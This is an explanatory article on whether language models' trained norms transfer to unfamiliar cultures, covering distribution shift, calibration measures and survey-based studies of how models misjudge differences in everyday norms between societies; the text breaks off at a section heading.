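# Can a model know when its values training does not transfer to an unfamiliar culture?

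## What does it mean for trained values not to transfer to a culture?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and human feedback what people consider polite, fair or offensive. Most of that material comes from a few societies, but people in nearly every society ask the models for advice. Norms are a society's shared expectations about how acceptable a behaviour is in a given situation. They differ between societies, so advice that suits the societies a model learned from can be wrong for a user elsewhere.

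Suppose a junior employee spots a mistake in a plan that a senior manager is presenting to a full meeting room, and asks a chatbot whether to point it out now. In the Netherlands the answer is probably yes. Cultural Atlas' *Dutch Culture*, a profile in an online guide to national customs, describes Dutch colleagues as likely to disagree openly and point out errors, because they think softer wording hides the meaning. According to Cultural Atlas' *Thai Culture*, people in Thailand expect the person of higher status to open a difficult conversation. A junior employee who interrupts a manager in Bangkok breaks that expectation in front of people whose opinion the manager cares about. People from the two kinds of workplace can misread each other badly. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a Chinese marketing manager named Shen who felt humiliated when colleagues challenged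 her decisions in a meeting. Several of those colleagues then congratulated her on her presentation.

Models do not always make this mistake. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) put nearly the same question to two models. GPT-4, from OpenAI, answered that it would speak up, but diplomatically and perhaps in private. Ernie 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered that it would wait for a suitable moment and phrase the correction as a request for advice, which lets the leader save face. Both answers would be acceptable in most offices, though a Dutch manager might find them indirect. The problem arises when the user needs a definite answer and people in the two societies want opposite ones.

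### Where a model's norms come from

A developer first pretrains a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model learns manners at this stage, roughly in proportion to how often people have written about them. Values training then shapes what the model treats as acceptable, mainly through human preference judgments and written principles. Raters compare two answers and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. Some developers also write down principles and have a model grade answers against them. Before either step, the model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers.

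In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 value-laden questions about topics such as immigration and abortion to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at intervals during training. Supervised fine-tuning set most of the models' stances, and did so early. One Llama model, fine-tuned on the English part of a collection of real chatbot conversations, moved 38 percentage points towards neutral answers on immigration, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training steps. The same model fine-tuned on machine-written examples instead moved 15 points towards supporting immigration. Preference training on standard data then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. The experiment covers only political stances in small models and does not examine pretraining, so it cannot settle where a norm about correcting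 one's boss comes from. But it does show that a model can acquire a stance by accident. The neutral answers in the chatbot conversations came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and the Llama model seems to have picked up its tendency not to take sides.

The people who write the training text and judge the answers were not chosen to represent the world. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe the training text as culturally imbalanced and note that Asian communities remain underrepresented in the collections of human value judgments that researchers use. They add that a rater who prefers one answer may be rewarding its fluency or accuracy, which also rewards any norm the answer contains, even if the rater never considered it. A company could therefore hire raters in every country and still learn little about their norms from the answers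 they preferred.

### Input shift and norm shift

Statisticians call it distribution shift when a model's training data differ from the cases it handles in use. Here x is a case, the employee's question with any context it includes, and y is the right answer, either "say it now" or "wait". The distribution of the training data splits into p(x), how often each kind of case occurs, and p(y | x), how often each answer is right for a given case. Either part can change between training and use.

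In an input shift the cases change and the right answers do not:

p_use(x) ≠ p_train(x), while p_use(y | x) = p_train(y | x)

Suppose a model has learned from Dutch office meetings that people should correct senior colleagues openly, and a deckhand on a Dutch trawler asks it whether to correct the skipper. If Dutch crews think about candour as Dutch office workers do, the same answer holds, and the only risk is that the model has seen too few examples from boats to apply it. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates it with a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them, which look different but should get the same labels.

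In a norm shift the same case has a different right answer in another society:

p_use(y | x) ≠ p_train(y | x)

The employee in Bangkok may type exactly the sentence that the employee in Utrecht typed, so x is the same, but the right answer is different. Statisticians call this concept shift or conditional shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of Americans in different regions using different words for the same soft drink. In the worst case it describes, the distribution of inputs stays the same while every label flips, and nobody who sees only the inputs can tell that anything has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change takes place outside the learning procedure and any remedy has to bring in information about the new right answers. Out-of-distribution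 detection methods score how unlike the training data an input is. They use only x, which puts them at a disadvantage in detecting concept shift.

The picture is less bleak than the worst case, and one line of probability shows why. Let c stand for the society in which the question arises. Then

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The overall chance that an answer is right is an average over societies, weighted by how likely each is to be the one asking. Suppose nine in ten of the judgments behind the training come from societies where speaking up is right 90% of the time, and one in ten from societies where it is right 20% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, so a model that fits its training data perfectly will recommend speaking up. In the second group, that advice is wrong four times in five. The mix of people asking, p(c | x), has changed since training, but each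 society's norm has stayed the same.

The same mistake is therefore a norm shift when the question leaves out the society and an input shift when the question names it. "A junior employee in Thailand" is a rarer case than "a junior employee", but it has a stable right answer, which the training data may or may not cover. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests how much naming the country helps. Its benchmark has 9,261 scenarios about norms in 75 countries. In one, which closely resembles the opening case, a colleague in Thailand has presented a project plan with several errors, and the documented norm is to point them out indirectly. When three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) gave free-form advice with no country in the prompt, their advice matched the documented norm 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries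 than for the rest. Naming the country cut that gap to between 7 and 9 points, so most of it came from leaving the country out. A language model wrote the scenarios from Cultural Atlas profiles, so the benchmark measures agreement with one guidebook, but that can't easily explain such a large drop.

Users often do not name their country because it is obvious to them. A model would have to infer it from clues in their questions, such as the language, a surname, a currency, or a form of address.

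### Knowing, doubting and telling

Three abilities are easy to confuse: knowing another society's norm, knowing that one does not know it, and flagging this to the user. A flag is any output that warns that a learned norm may not apply, such as a caveat, a question or an abstention.

A model can have any of them without the next. It may be right about Thailand and just as confident about Laos, where it is guessing. It may give a low probability for Laos when a researcher asks for one, yet give the employee two confident paragraphs because nobody asked for a probability. A model can also give a warning without knowing whether one is needed. If it ends every answer with a reminder that customs vary, including the Thai and Dutch answers and those unrelated to culture, the reminder doesn't help the employee tell which answers are guesses.

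Even a model that knows a norm can fail to act on it. When told the country, the three models that Arif and colleagues tested picked the documented behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but produced it in free-form advice only 58% to 75% of the time. Guessing could explain most of this gap, since random choice would get half of the two-option questions right. If a model either knows the norm or guesses blindly, the three models knew about 51%, 67% and 75% of the norms and produced 58%, 63% and 75%. A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing. When a single false sentence in the prompt asserted the opposite of the real norm, the share of free-form answers that followed the real one fell by 32 to 47 points, and the models often gave way even on scenarios where they had shown they knew the norm by answering correctly from the country's name alone.

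### Measuring whether a model knows its limits

Researchers test whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge by comparing its confidence with its accuracy. The confidence may be a percentage that the model states or the probability that the network assigns to its answer. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

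The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ_g (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N the number of all answers. Say a model answers 100 questions about workplace norms. On 50 of them it reports 90% confidence and gets 40 right, which is 80%. On the other 50 it reports 60% and gets 20 right, which is 40%. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, and the ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points. The model is overconfident throughout, but its confidence does carry information, because it tends to be higher where the model is right.

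AUROC captures that last property, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the score is the model's confidence, the positive cases are its right answers, and the negative cases are its wrong ones. In the example, 40 of the 60 right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong answers have the higher of the two confidence levels. Of the 2,400 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 and ties in 1,000, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71.

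A useful AUROC makes selective prediction possible, where the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the example would answer half the questions and get 80% of those right, compared with 60% of the whole set.

Consider a model that is right 40% of the time and always gives its confidence as 95%. All its answers fall into one group, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 95 − 40, so the ECE is 55 points. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. With any confidence threshold, the model either answers everything, at 40% accuracy, or answers nothing. Suppose an engineer then corrects the confidence to 40% for every answer. The ECE drops to zero, a perfect score, and the AUROC stays at 0.5. The confidence now matches the model's average accuracy, but an employee still can't use it to tell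 which advice is bad. Conversely, a model that gives 95% when it is right and 94% when it is wrong has a poor ECE, even though a threshold between the two numbers would separate its right and wrong answers perfectly.

An expected calibration error (ECE) pooled across societies can hide a model's overconfidence about unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer. It gets 69 of 75 questions about its home society right, and 11 of 25 about other societies. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its pooled ECE is zero. But its confidence is 12 points too low on its home society, where its accuracy is 92%, and 36 points too high on the others, where its accuracy is 44%. A calibration figure is evidence about cultural transfer only if the evaluators computed it separately for each society.

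### Ignorance and disagreement

All these measures assume that each question has a right answer. Questions about cultural facts, such as the date of a festival, usually do. But members of a society may disagree about a norm, and then a model can be unsure for two reasons. One is model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be removed with more data. The other is human disagreement, which remains because members of the society judge differently. Statisticians usually treat this uncertainty as aleatoric, or due to irreducible chance.

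Surveys of operating theatre staff have covered a situation close to the opening case. *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) used an airline crew questionnaire adapted for hospital staff, which included the statement that junior team members should not question the decisions of senior ones. *The role of communication in the operating theatre* (Belanger, Fitzgerald and O'Shaughnessy, 2026) reports that 91% of 74 trainee anaesthetists in Ireland disagreed with a version of this statement and none agreed. In the same survey, 93% rejected a related statement, that doctors who encourage suggestions from the theatre team are weak leaders. *Attitudes Toward Patient Safety in Operating Rooms* (Tlili, Aouicha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of 303 theatre staff in Tunisia rejected that second statement. The Irish trainees had just attended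 a compulsory communication workshop, and most of the Tunisian respondents were nurses, so the figures illustrate the idea but do not measure a difference between the two countries.

A model that knew everything about the Irish trainees could be nearly certain of their answer. One that knew everything about the Tunisian staff would still be unsure what the next person would say, and ought to be. Yet a model that has no idea can be just as unsure. The two can be separated on paper. Let h range over the hypotheses about a society that the model's evidence leaves open. With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, and I for the information that knowing h would give about y,

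H[p(y | x)] = E_h H[p(y | x, h)] + I(y; h | x)

The first term on the right is the disagreement among people under each hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses, and the second is the model's ignorance of which hypothesis is true. If a model is sure that half the people in a society accept public correction and half don't, it has one bit of uncertainty, all from human disagreement. If it thinks there is an even chance that everyone accepts public correction or no one does, it also has one bit, all from its own ignorance. In the first case, the model should tell the employee that people there differ and suggest finding out what their manager is like. In the second, it should say that it doesn't know the custom there and suggest asking a colleague.

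Disagreement also makes "accuracy" ambiguous. Suppose 60% of people in an office would resent a public correction, and a model rates it unacceptable with 95% confidence. The model is right about the majority view, but its confidence is 35 points too high as a prediction about a particular manager in that office. *Whose Norms?* (2026) finds that models can match the majority choice on a norm while failing to match how divided people are. People agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, which is a problem for any benchmark that treats one answer per country as the truth.

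Some disagreement that seems irreducible is due to missing detail. Sexton and colleagues found that 94% of intensive care staff rejected steep hierarchies, compared with 55% of consultant surgeons. The intensive care staff all worked in one American hospital and the surgeons worked in five countries, so the gap could reflect profession, place or both. Still, telling a model the respondent's job would probably reduce its uncertainty.

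### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

Nearly all the evidence on cultural transfer sorts people by country, because the large value surveys do. Country is a rough stand-in for culture, but not an arbitrary one. In *Whose Norms?*, country explained more of the variation in judgments of norms than age or gender did, for both people and models. Yao and colleagues try to define communities more precisely, using ethnicity, length of residence, main language, family background and self-described identity as well as nationality. They also sample by region within China and by ethnic group within Singapore.

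The surveys also have a weakness, because the values people and models express vary with the setting. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, had GPT-4o answer 72 two-option opinion questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. When it only had to pick an option, 2% of its answers for China fell outside the choices. When it had to write an editorial or speak at a community forum on the same questions, 40% of its answers for China took no side a grader could identify.

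Norms can also differ within a country. A deckhand and an office worker may not share a view of candour, and a Thai employee of a Dutch firm in Bangkok faces two sets of expectations. If the model knows only that the country is Thailand, it can't tell which set the employee's manager holds.

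## Where do models misjudge the norms of other societies?

Researchers identify where a model misjudges norms by comparing its answers with a record of what people in different societies accept. Most studies use one of four records. Each has a different definition of a right answer, so high scores on them mean different things.

### What counts as a right answer

The best known record of different societies' values is the World Values Survey, in which interviewers question representative samples of adults in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morality. One set of questions asks how justifiable actions such as divorce or euthanasia are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). When testing models, researchers treat a country's average answer, or the whole spread of its answers, as correct. The answers show people's convictions about large and often contested matters, but provide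 little information about how to behave in a meeting.

The Moral Machine, an online game, asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Researchers calculate the preferences of each country's players, such as how strongly they favored sparing the young over the old, and score models on how closely they match those preferences. The players chose to take part, and hardly anyone will ever face such a decision.

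In NormAd (Rao et al., 2025), a model reads descriptions of situations involving everyday etiquette in 75 countries and judges whether the behaviour in each is socially acceptable. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, argue that such yes-or-no labels cannot show whether a model understands how societies differ. Testing that requires people in many societies to rate how acceptable the same behaviours are.

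A test of flagging also needs graded ratings from two societies. To decide whether a model should have warned the employee in Bangkok, an evaluator has to know what Thais think of correcting a manager in public and what people think of it in the society whose norm the model would otherwise apply. A warning is useful only if the two views differ. The ratings have to be graded because a yes-or-no label can put two societies on opposite sides when opinion in both is nearly evenly split, or on the same side when one welcomes the behaviour and the other barely tolerates it.

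The Global Study of Everyday Norms comes closest to this. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) combined 15 behaviours, including arguing, kissing, eating and using a mobile phone, with ten situations, including a funeral, a job interview and the workplace, to make 150 scenarios. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies each rated some of the scenarios on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The right answer for a scenario in a given society is the average rating there, typically from about 54 people.

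The samples are not representative, since most respondents were students. About 9,800 of the 25,422 respondents did not pass the attention check, and pass rates varied widely between societies. Still, the survey also measured belief in God and two other values, and its country averages on these correlated at .73 to .85 with those of nationally representative surveys.

### Four models and 150 everyday norms

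Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate the average rating that people in each of the 90 societies would give each scenario. The researchers did not test GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.1, which were available by the time they finished. Each model gave five estimates for every scenario and society, which the researchers averaged. They noticed two patterns in GPT-5's answers and registered both as predictions before querying the other three models, and both predictions held.

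One of the patterns was that the models made societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages:

compression = SD across societies (model's estimates) / SD across societies (survey averages)

where SD is the standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means that the model gets the size of the differences right. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so they estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Some of the spread in the survey is noise, because 54 people can't speak for a whole society, but removing that noise only raises the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54.

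A model could understate every difference between societies and still rank them correctly by strictness. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the models' estimates with the survey averages across societies for each scenario. The correlations averaged between .23 and .33, or between .26 and .40 after correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers.

| Model | Size of differences between societies (1 is correct) | Correlation across societies, per scenario | Correlation across scenarios, per society |
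| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 |

As the last column shows, the models order the 150 scenarios within a given society much as its people do, since singing at a funeral is considered worse than singing at a party almost everywhere. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to a society's mean ratings than the personal ratings of 82% of that society's respondents were. For the other three models, the figure was between 46% and 58%. The knowledge the models lack is mostly about how norms differ between societies, and flags concern only those differences.

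The models exaggerated the differences between scenarios within one society, spreading their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did. Caution about giving extreme ratings therefore does not explain why they understated the differences between societies.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .12 for using a mobile phone and .07 for talking. It was .16 for arguing, the behaviour closest to correcting one's manager. The order of the behaviours was nearly the same for the other models, so asking a second model would not have helped much.

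Eriksson and colleagues found that the models did best on behaviours that people object to mainly because they are vulgar. This was their other registered prediction, and it held even after they allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario. They suggest that people may write more openly about differences in sexual manners, giving models more to learn from. The study covered only 15 behaviours, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, models are worst at norms that people don't write down because everyone around them already knows them.

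### Are norms in richer countries easier to estimate?

At first sight, the models seem to know rich societies better. Eriksson and colleagues measured each model's average error per society, after removing any general tendency to rate everything there too high or too low. The error fell as the Human Development Index rose, with correlations between −.52 and −.77 across 85 societies. (The index combines income, education and life expectancy.)

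Most of this gradient disappears once the analysis accounts for two properties of the survey ratings. The first is how far a society's norms are from the world average. Societies with high development scores tend to be closer to it, so a model that predicts average norms for every society will do well on them without any information specific to them. The second is how much a society's ratings vary across the 150 scenarios. The models exaggerate the contrast between situations, so they better fit societies whose people draw sharp contrasts, and these societies also tend to be more developed.

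With development and spread in the same regression, the standardized effect of development on error shrank to −0.14 for GPT-5 and −0.17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was no longer distinguishable from zero for the other two models. Development and spread correlate at .71, so the regression cannot fully separate their effects. Some of the models' apparent error in poorer societies could also be survey error, if inattentive respondents were more common there. People who answer at random pull their society's averages towards the middle of the scale, which narrows the spread.

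A further analysis in the same study supports this. If a society rates a behaviour one point stricter than the world average, an accurate model would lower its estimate by one point too. The models lowered theirs by 0.18 to 0.29 of a point for Western societies, depending on the model, by 0.18 to 0.33 for African societies, and by 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. So they predicted the distinctive features of Western norms no better than those of other societies. Their errors were smaller for the West mainly because Western norms are closer to the world average.

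### Too few reasons to flag

A model that underestimates differences between societies will rarely warn anyone about them. Suppose the true differences from the average society's norm follow a bell curve, and a system flags a question whenever it estimates that the local norm differs from that average by more than one standard deviation of the true differences. Then 32% of cases deserve a flag. If the standard deviation of the model's estimates is only 0.47 times that of the true differences, the system will flag about 3%. Even if the model ordered the societies perfectly, so that every flag was right, the system would miss nine in ten of the cases that deserved one.

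If the correlation between estimated and true differences were .3, which is closer to what Eriksson and colleagues measured, the system would miss about 95% of those cases, and more than half of its few flags would be false alarms. An engineer could make up for the compression by lowering the threshold until the system again flags 32% of cases, but only about 35% of those flags would be right, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

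GPT-5 declined to give an estimate in only 195 of 82,935 calls, and the other models in the study never declined. Eriksson and colleagues had instructed the models to write only a number, so this is weak evidence about what they would tell a user. The researchers also did not ask how confident the models were, and they cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or whether the questions failed to bring it out.

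The researchers also had the models rate the scenarios with no society named. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these ratings were closest to those the same model gave for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. But the models' ratings were not especially close to Americans' own, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 surveyed societies, depending on the model. By default, then, the models apply their own, partly wrong picture of American norms, so even an American user can get advice that doesn't fit.

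### Cultural distance

A warning system would be much easier to build if one number per country could predict where a model goes wrong. The usual candidate is cultural distance, which Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* because psychologists had drawn so many of their findings from such societies, above all the United States. They measured countries' cultural distance from the United States and from China, and the method works from any starting country.

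The calculation comes from population genetics. Geneticists measure how far two populations have drifted apart with the fixation index, which compares the frequencies of gene variants in each. As *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains, the cultural version replaces gene variants with cultural traits and asks how far groups depart from what one would expect if everyone learned from everyone else. In the simplest form of the index, let H be the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers to a survey question. Then

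F = (H_pooled − H_within) / H_pooled

where H_within is the average of that chance inside each of the two societies, and H_pooled is the chance after mixing them in equal numbers.

Suppose 90% of people in one society and 40% in another answer yes to a question. Two people chosen at random from the first society give different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and two from the second with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, for an average of 0.33. In an equal mix of the two populations, 65% answer yes, so the probability that two people differ is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.455. The distance on this question is (0.455 − 0.33) / 0.455, or about 0.27. Combining many questions gives one number for the pair of societies, which is 0 when both give the same mix of answers to every question and 1 when everyone within each society agrees but the two societies disagree on every question.

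Actual distances are much smaller. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* used the index for international students on an American business course, whose home countries were between 0.025 and 0.192 from the United States. Even at 0.192, most of the variation in answers is between people from the same country. The index is based on World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 85 nations, collected between 2005 and 2014, so it describes values, and its data are more than a decade old.

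### The 2023 result and what came after

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues applied this measure to language models. They gave the World Values Survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 answers to each question, and correlated its average answers with those of people in each country. The model's answers tended to resemble people's less in countries culturally further from the United States, with a correlation of −.70 across the 49 nations with data on both. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

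This result can't show that models know less about distant cultures, though people often cite it as proof. Atari and colleagues asked the model for its own answers and did not ask it to predict anyone else's. They found that its default values resembled American ones, which leaves open how much it knew about Ethiopia. The model's resemblance to a country correlated more strongly with the country's Human Development Index and income per head (.85 for both) than with its cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries, wealth, closeness to American values and internet access tend to go together, so no one can say which of these matters.

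In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) put 63 questions about values to ten models in 11 languages. The answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan's inclusion suggests that the models' resemblance to a country's values does not decline steadily with that country's distance from the United States. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and took progressive positions on a few, such as social tolerance.

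Later work also distinguished a model's default answers from its knowledge of a country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They measured the gap, from 0 to 1, between each answer and the spread of answers in the matching country. Some gap is unavoidable because a single answer can't match a divided population. GPT-5.4's average gap fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when it had to predict how a person from the country would answer, but only to 0.336 when the prompt just mentioned that the user came from there.

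GPT-5.4 therefore had more information about other countries' values than it used when a user told it where they were from. That could be the right behaviour, because the prompt asked for the model's own view, and changing its opinions to suit the user's nationality would also be a fault. But a user who mentions living in Jordan and asks for advice may not realize that the model could describe Jordanian opinion more accurately if asked. Prediction helped most in Jordan for three of the four models, with Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also near the top. For these countries, the models' default answers were far from local opinion, but the models could predict part of the difference.

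### Does distance predict bad advice?

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave users in ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a career abroad and a disagreement with a manager. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then compared each score with the result for the user's country on a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to the same range.

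On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey benchmark. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, followed by India at 0.82. Cultural distance from the United States doesn't fully explain these errors. Germany is culturally close, yet its gap was 0.68, not much smaller than India's. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points *less* individualist than the benchmark. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models reproduce an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, which no longer fits people there.

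The explanation is plausible because models that are poor at estimating how norms change could easily give an outdated picture of a country. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to estimate norms both today and twenty years ago, and compared the implied changes with an earlier survey. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%.

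The benchmark behind the Japanese result is shaky, however. The audit takes attitudes to divorce from question 45 of the survey's seventh wave, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists divorce as question 185. Leaving out the dilemmas about marriage and gender slightly increases the reversal, to −0.48. But two of the remaining seven dilemmas use the importance of religion as their benchmark, including one in which the user's family opposes therapy. Japan gets the most individualist score possible on the religion question, and it's hard to see why low religiosity should determine whether someone ought to see a therapist. The rescaling also looks wrong. China scores exactly 1.00 on deference to authority, which by the method described would require every Chinese respondent to have given the most deferential answer.

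The scores for the advice itself do not depend on the benchmark. When users wrote in English and named their country, the average was 3.05 for India, 3.50 for each of China, Japan and Mexico, 3.78 for Nigeria and 4.40 for Germany. The average for American users who named no country was 4.23. The models clearly adjusted to the country, and by far the most for India. They may have a more detailed picture of Indian family life than of Nigerian family life, though ten dilemmas are too few to establish that.

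In one dilemma, which resembles the case of the junior employee, the user is certain that a manager's decision is wrong and asks what to do. All three models tended to recommend caution, and this was the only dilemma on which their advice was reliably more deferential than the benchmark. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned workplace deference from professional writing such as human resources guides. A simpler explanation is that the user already tells the models that people in this workplace consider open objections disrespectful and that raising one could damage the user's career. A sensible adviser from any country would take that into account.

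These studies suggest that a society's distance from the United States is a rough guide to how badly a model's default answer will fit, at least on values, but a poor guide to how much the model has learned about the place. In the everyday-norms study, the models made larger errors for societies whose norms were more unusual compared with all the others, and they were no worse at identifying what is distinctive about Asian societies than about Western ones. A single number per country also isn't enough for a model to choose which questions to flag, because accuracy can vary by question. Across the same countries, GPT-5 was fairly good at predicting where people object to kissing but could barely predict where they object to talking.

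### Models built in China

If models learned their default values from the companies that make them, Chinese models should have different values from American ones. Haslett and colleagues tested ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, and ten from American companies. They asked the models 19 World Values Survey questions about how justifiable various actions are, gave them a questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in China and the United States.

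All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the Chinese models leaned slightly less toward American answers, but the difference was only about a tenth of the size of the lean itself. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference when the prompt did not assign the model a nationality. The models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. So the indirect answer that Baidu's Ernie 4.0 gave about correcting a boss in *LLM-GLOBE* doesn't show that Chinese models hold Chinese values in general.

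The questionnaire is weaker evidence than the survey questions because it barely distinguishes Chinese people from Americans. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The survey questions do distinguish the two populations, and the result there is clear, although the main comparison excludes five of the models because they refused to answer some items.

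Companies keep their training data secret, so the cause is uncertain. Haslett and colleagues point out that about half the text on the web is in English. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, which would pass on the older models' values. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. A user in Chengdu can't avoid the American default by switching to a Chinese model.

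### Do the results depend on how one asks?

Some researchers doubt that language models have stable values to measure. Models may favour whichever option comes first, and rewording a question can change the answer. Changing the task can too. GPT-4o, for example, took sides less often in editorials than on a questionnaire. If answers are this unstable, a reported lean towards one country's values might reflect little more than the questionnaire's wording.

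Language also affects models' moral verdicts. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. To find out why, Li and colleagues gave nine models hundreds of dilemmas in each language and separately told them which language to reason in. Changing the reasoning language moved the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the dilemma moved them by 3.5. The instructions included lines such as "You are a native Chinese speaker", so some of the effect of reasoning language may come from playing a role.

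These objections seriously weaken precise claims about particular models. In the advice audit, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became slightly more collectivist when users wrote in their own language, and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly more individualist. Both shifts were about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The audit relied on machine translation and on two language models as judges, whose scores correlated at only .58, and a different translation could easily reverse the shifts.

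The broader findings hold up better, because researchers have found them again with different wording and in different languages. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100, all four models underestimated the differences between societies in every version. The objection also applies less to their study than to most, because they asked for predictions about other people, which are right or wrong whether or not a model has values of its own. The underestimation is not new, since Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, found it on moral questions in GPT-2 and other models that are tiny by current standards. The American lean that Haslett and colleagues measured weakened only slightly when they wrote to the models in Chinese or told them they were Chinese.

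Writing prompts in the local language helps less than one might expect. Wedgwood and colleagues found that it moved three of the four models slightly further from local opinion when the prompt did not name a country. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that naming the cultural perspective improved the match more than changing the language did, and that naming it in the local language worked no better than naming it in English.

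Eriksson and colleagues found that local-language prompts helped modestly with everyday norms in a smaller test of 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The prompts raised the average correlation across societies by .04 to .12 and made up 22% to 69% of the missing spread. But a wider spread helps only if it matches real differences between societies. When the researchers tried every combination of four countries and their four languages, the extra differences matched the real ones better in only two of the four models.

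Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a good test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries' norms, whether prompted in English or Arabic, even though every prompt named the country. A model has even less information when an Algerian writes in Arabic without naming the country.

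## Does a model's stated confidence fall where its cultural knowledge ends?

A model that misjudges a society's norms would do less harm if it were also less confident about that society. Researchers have mostly tested whether confidence drops in this way for cultural facts, and have rarely tested it for norms.

### Confidence about cultural facts

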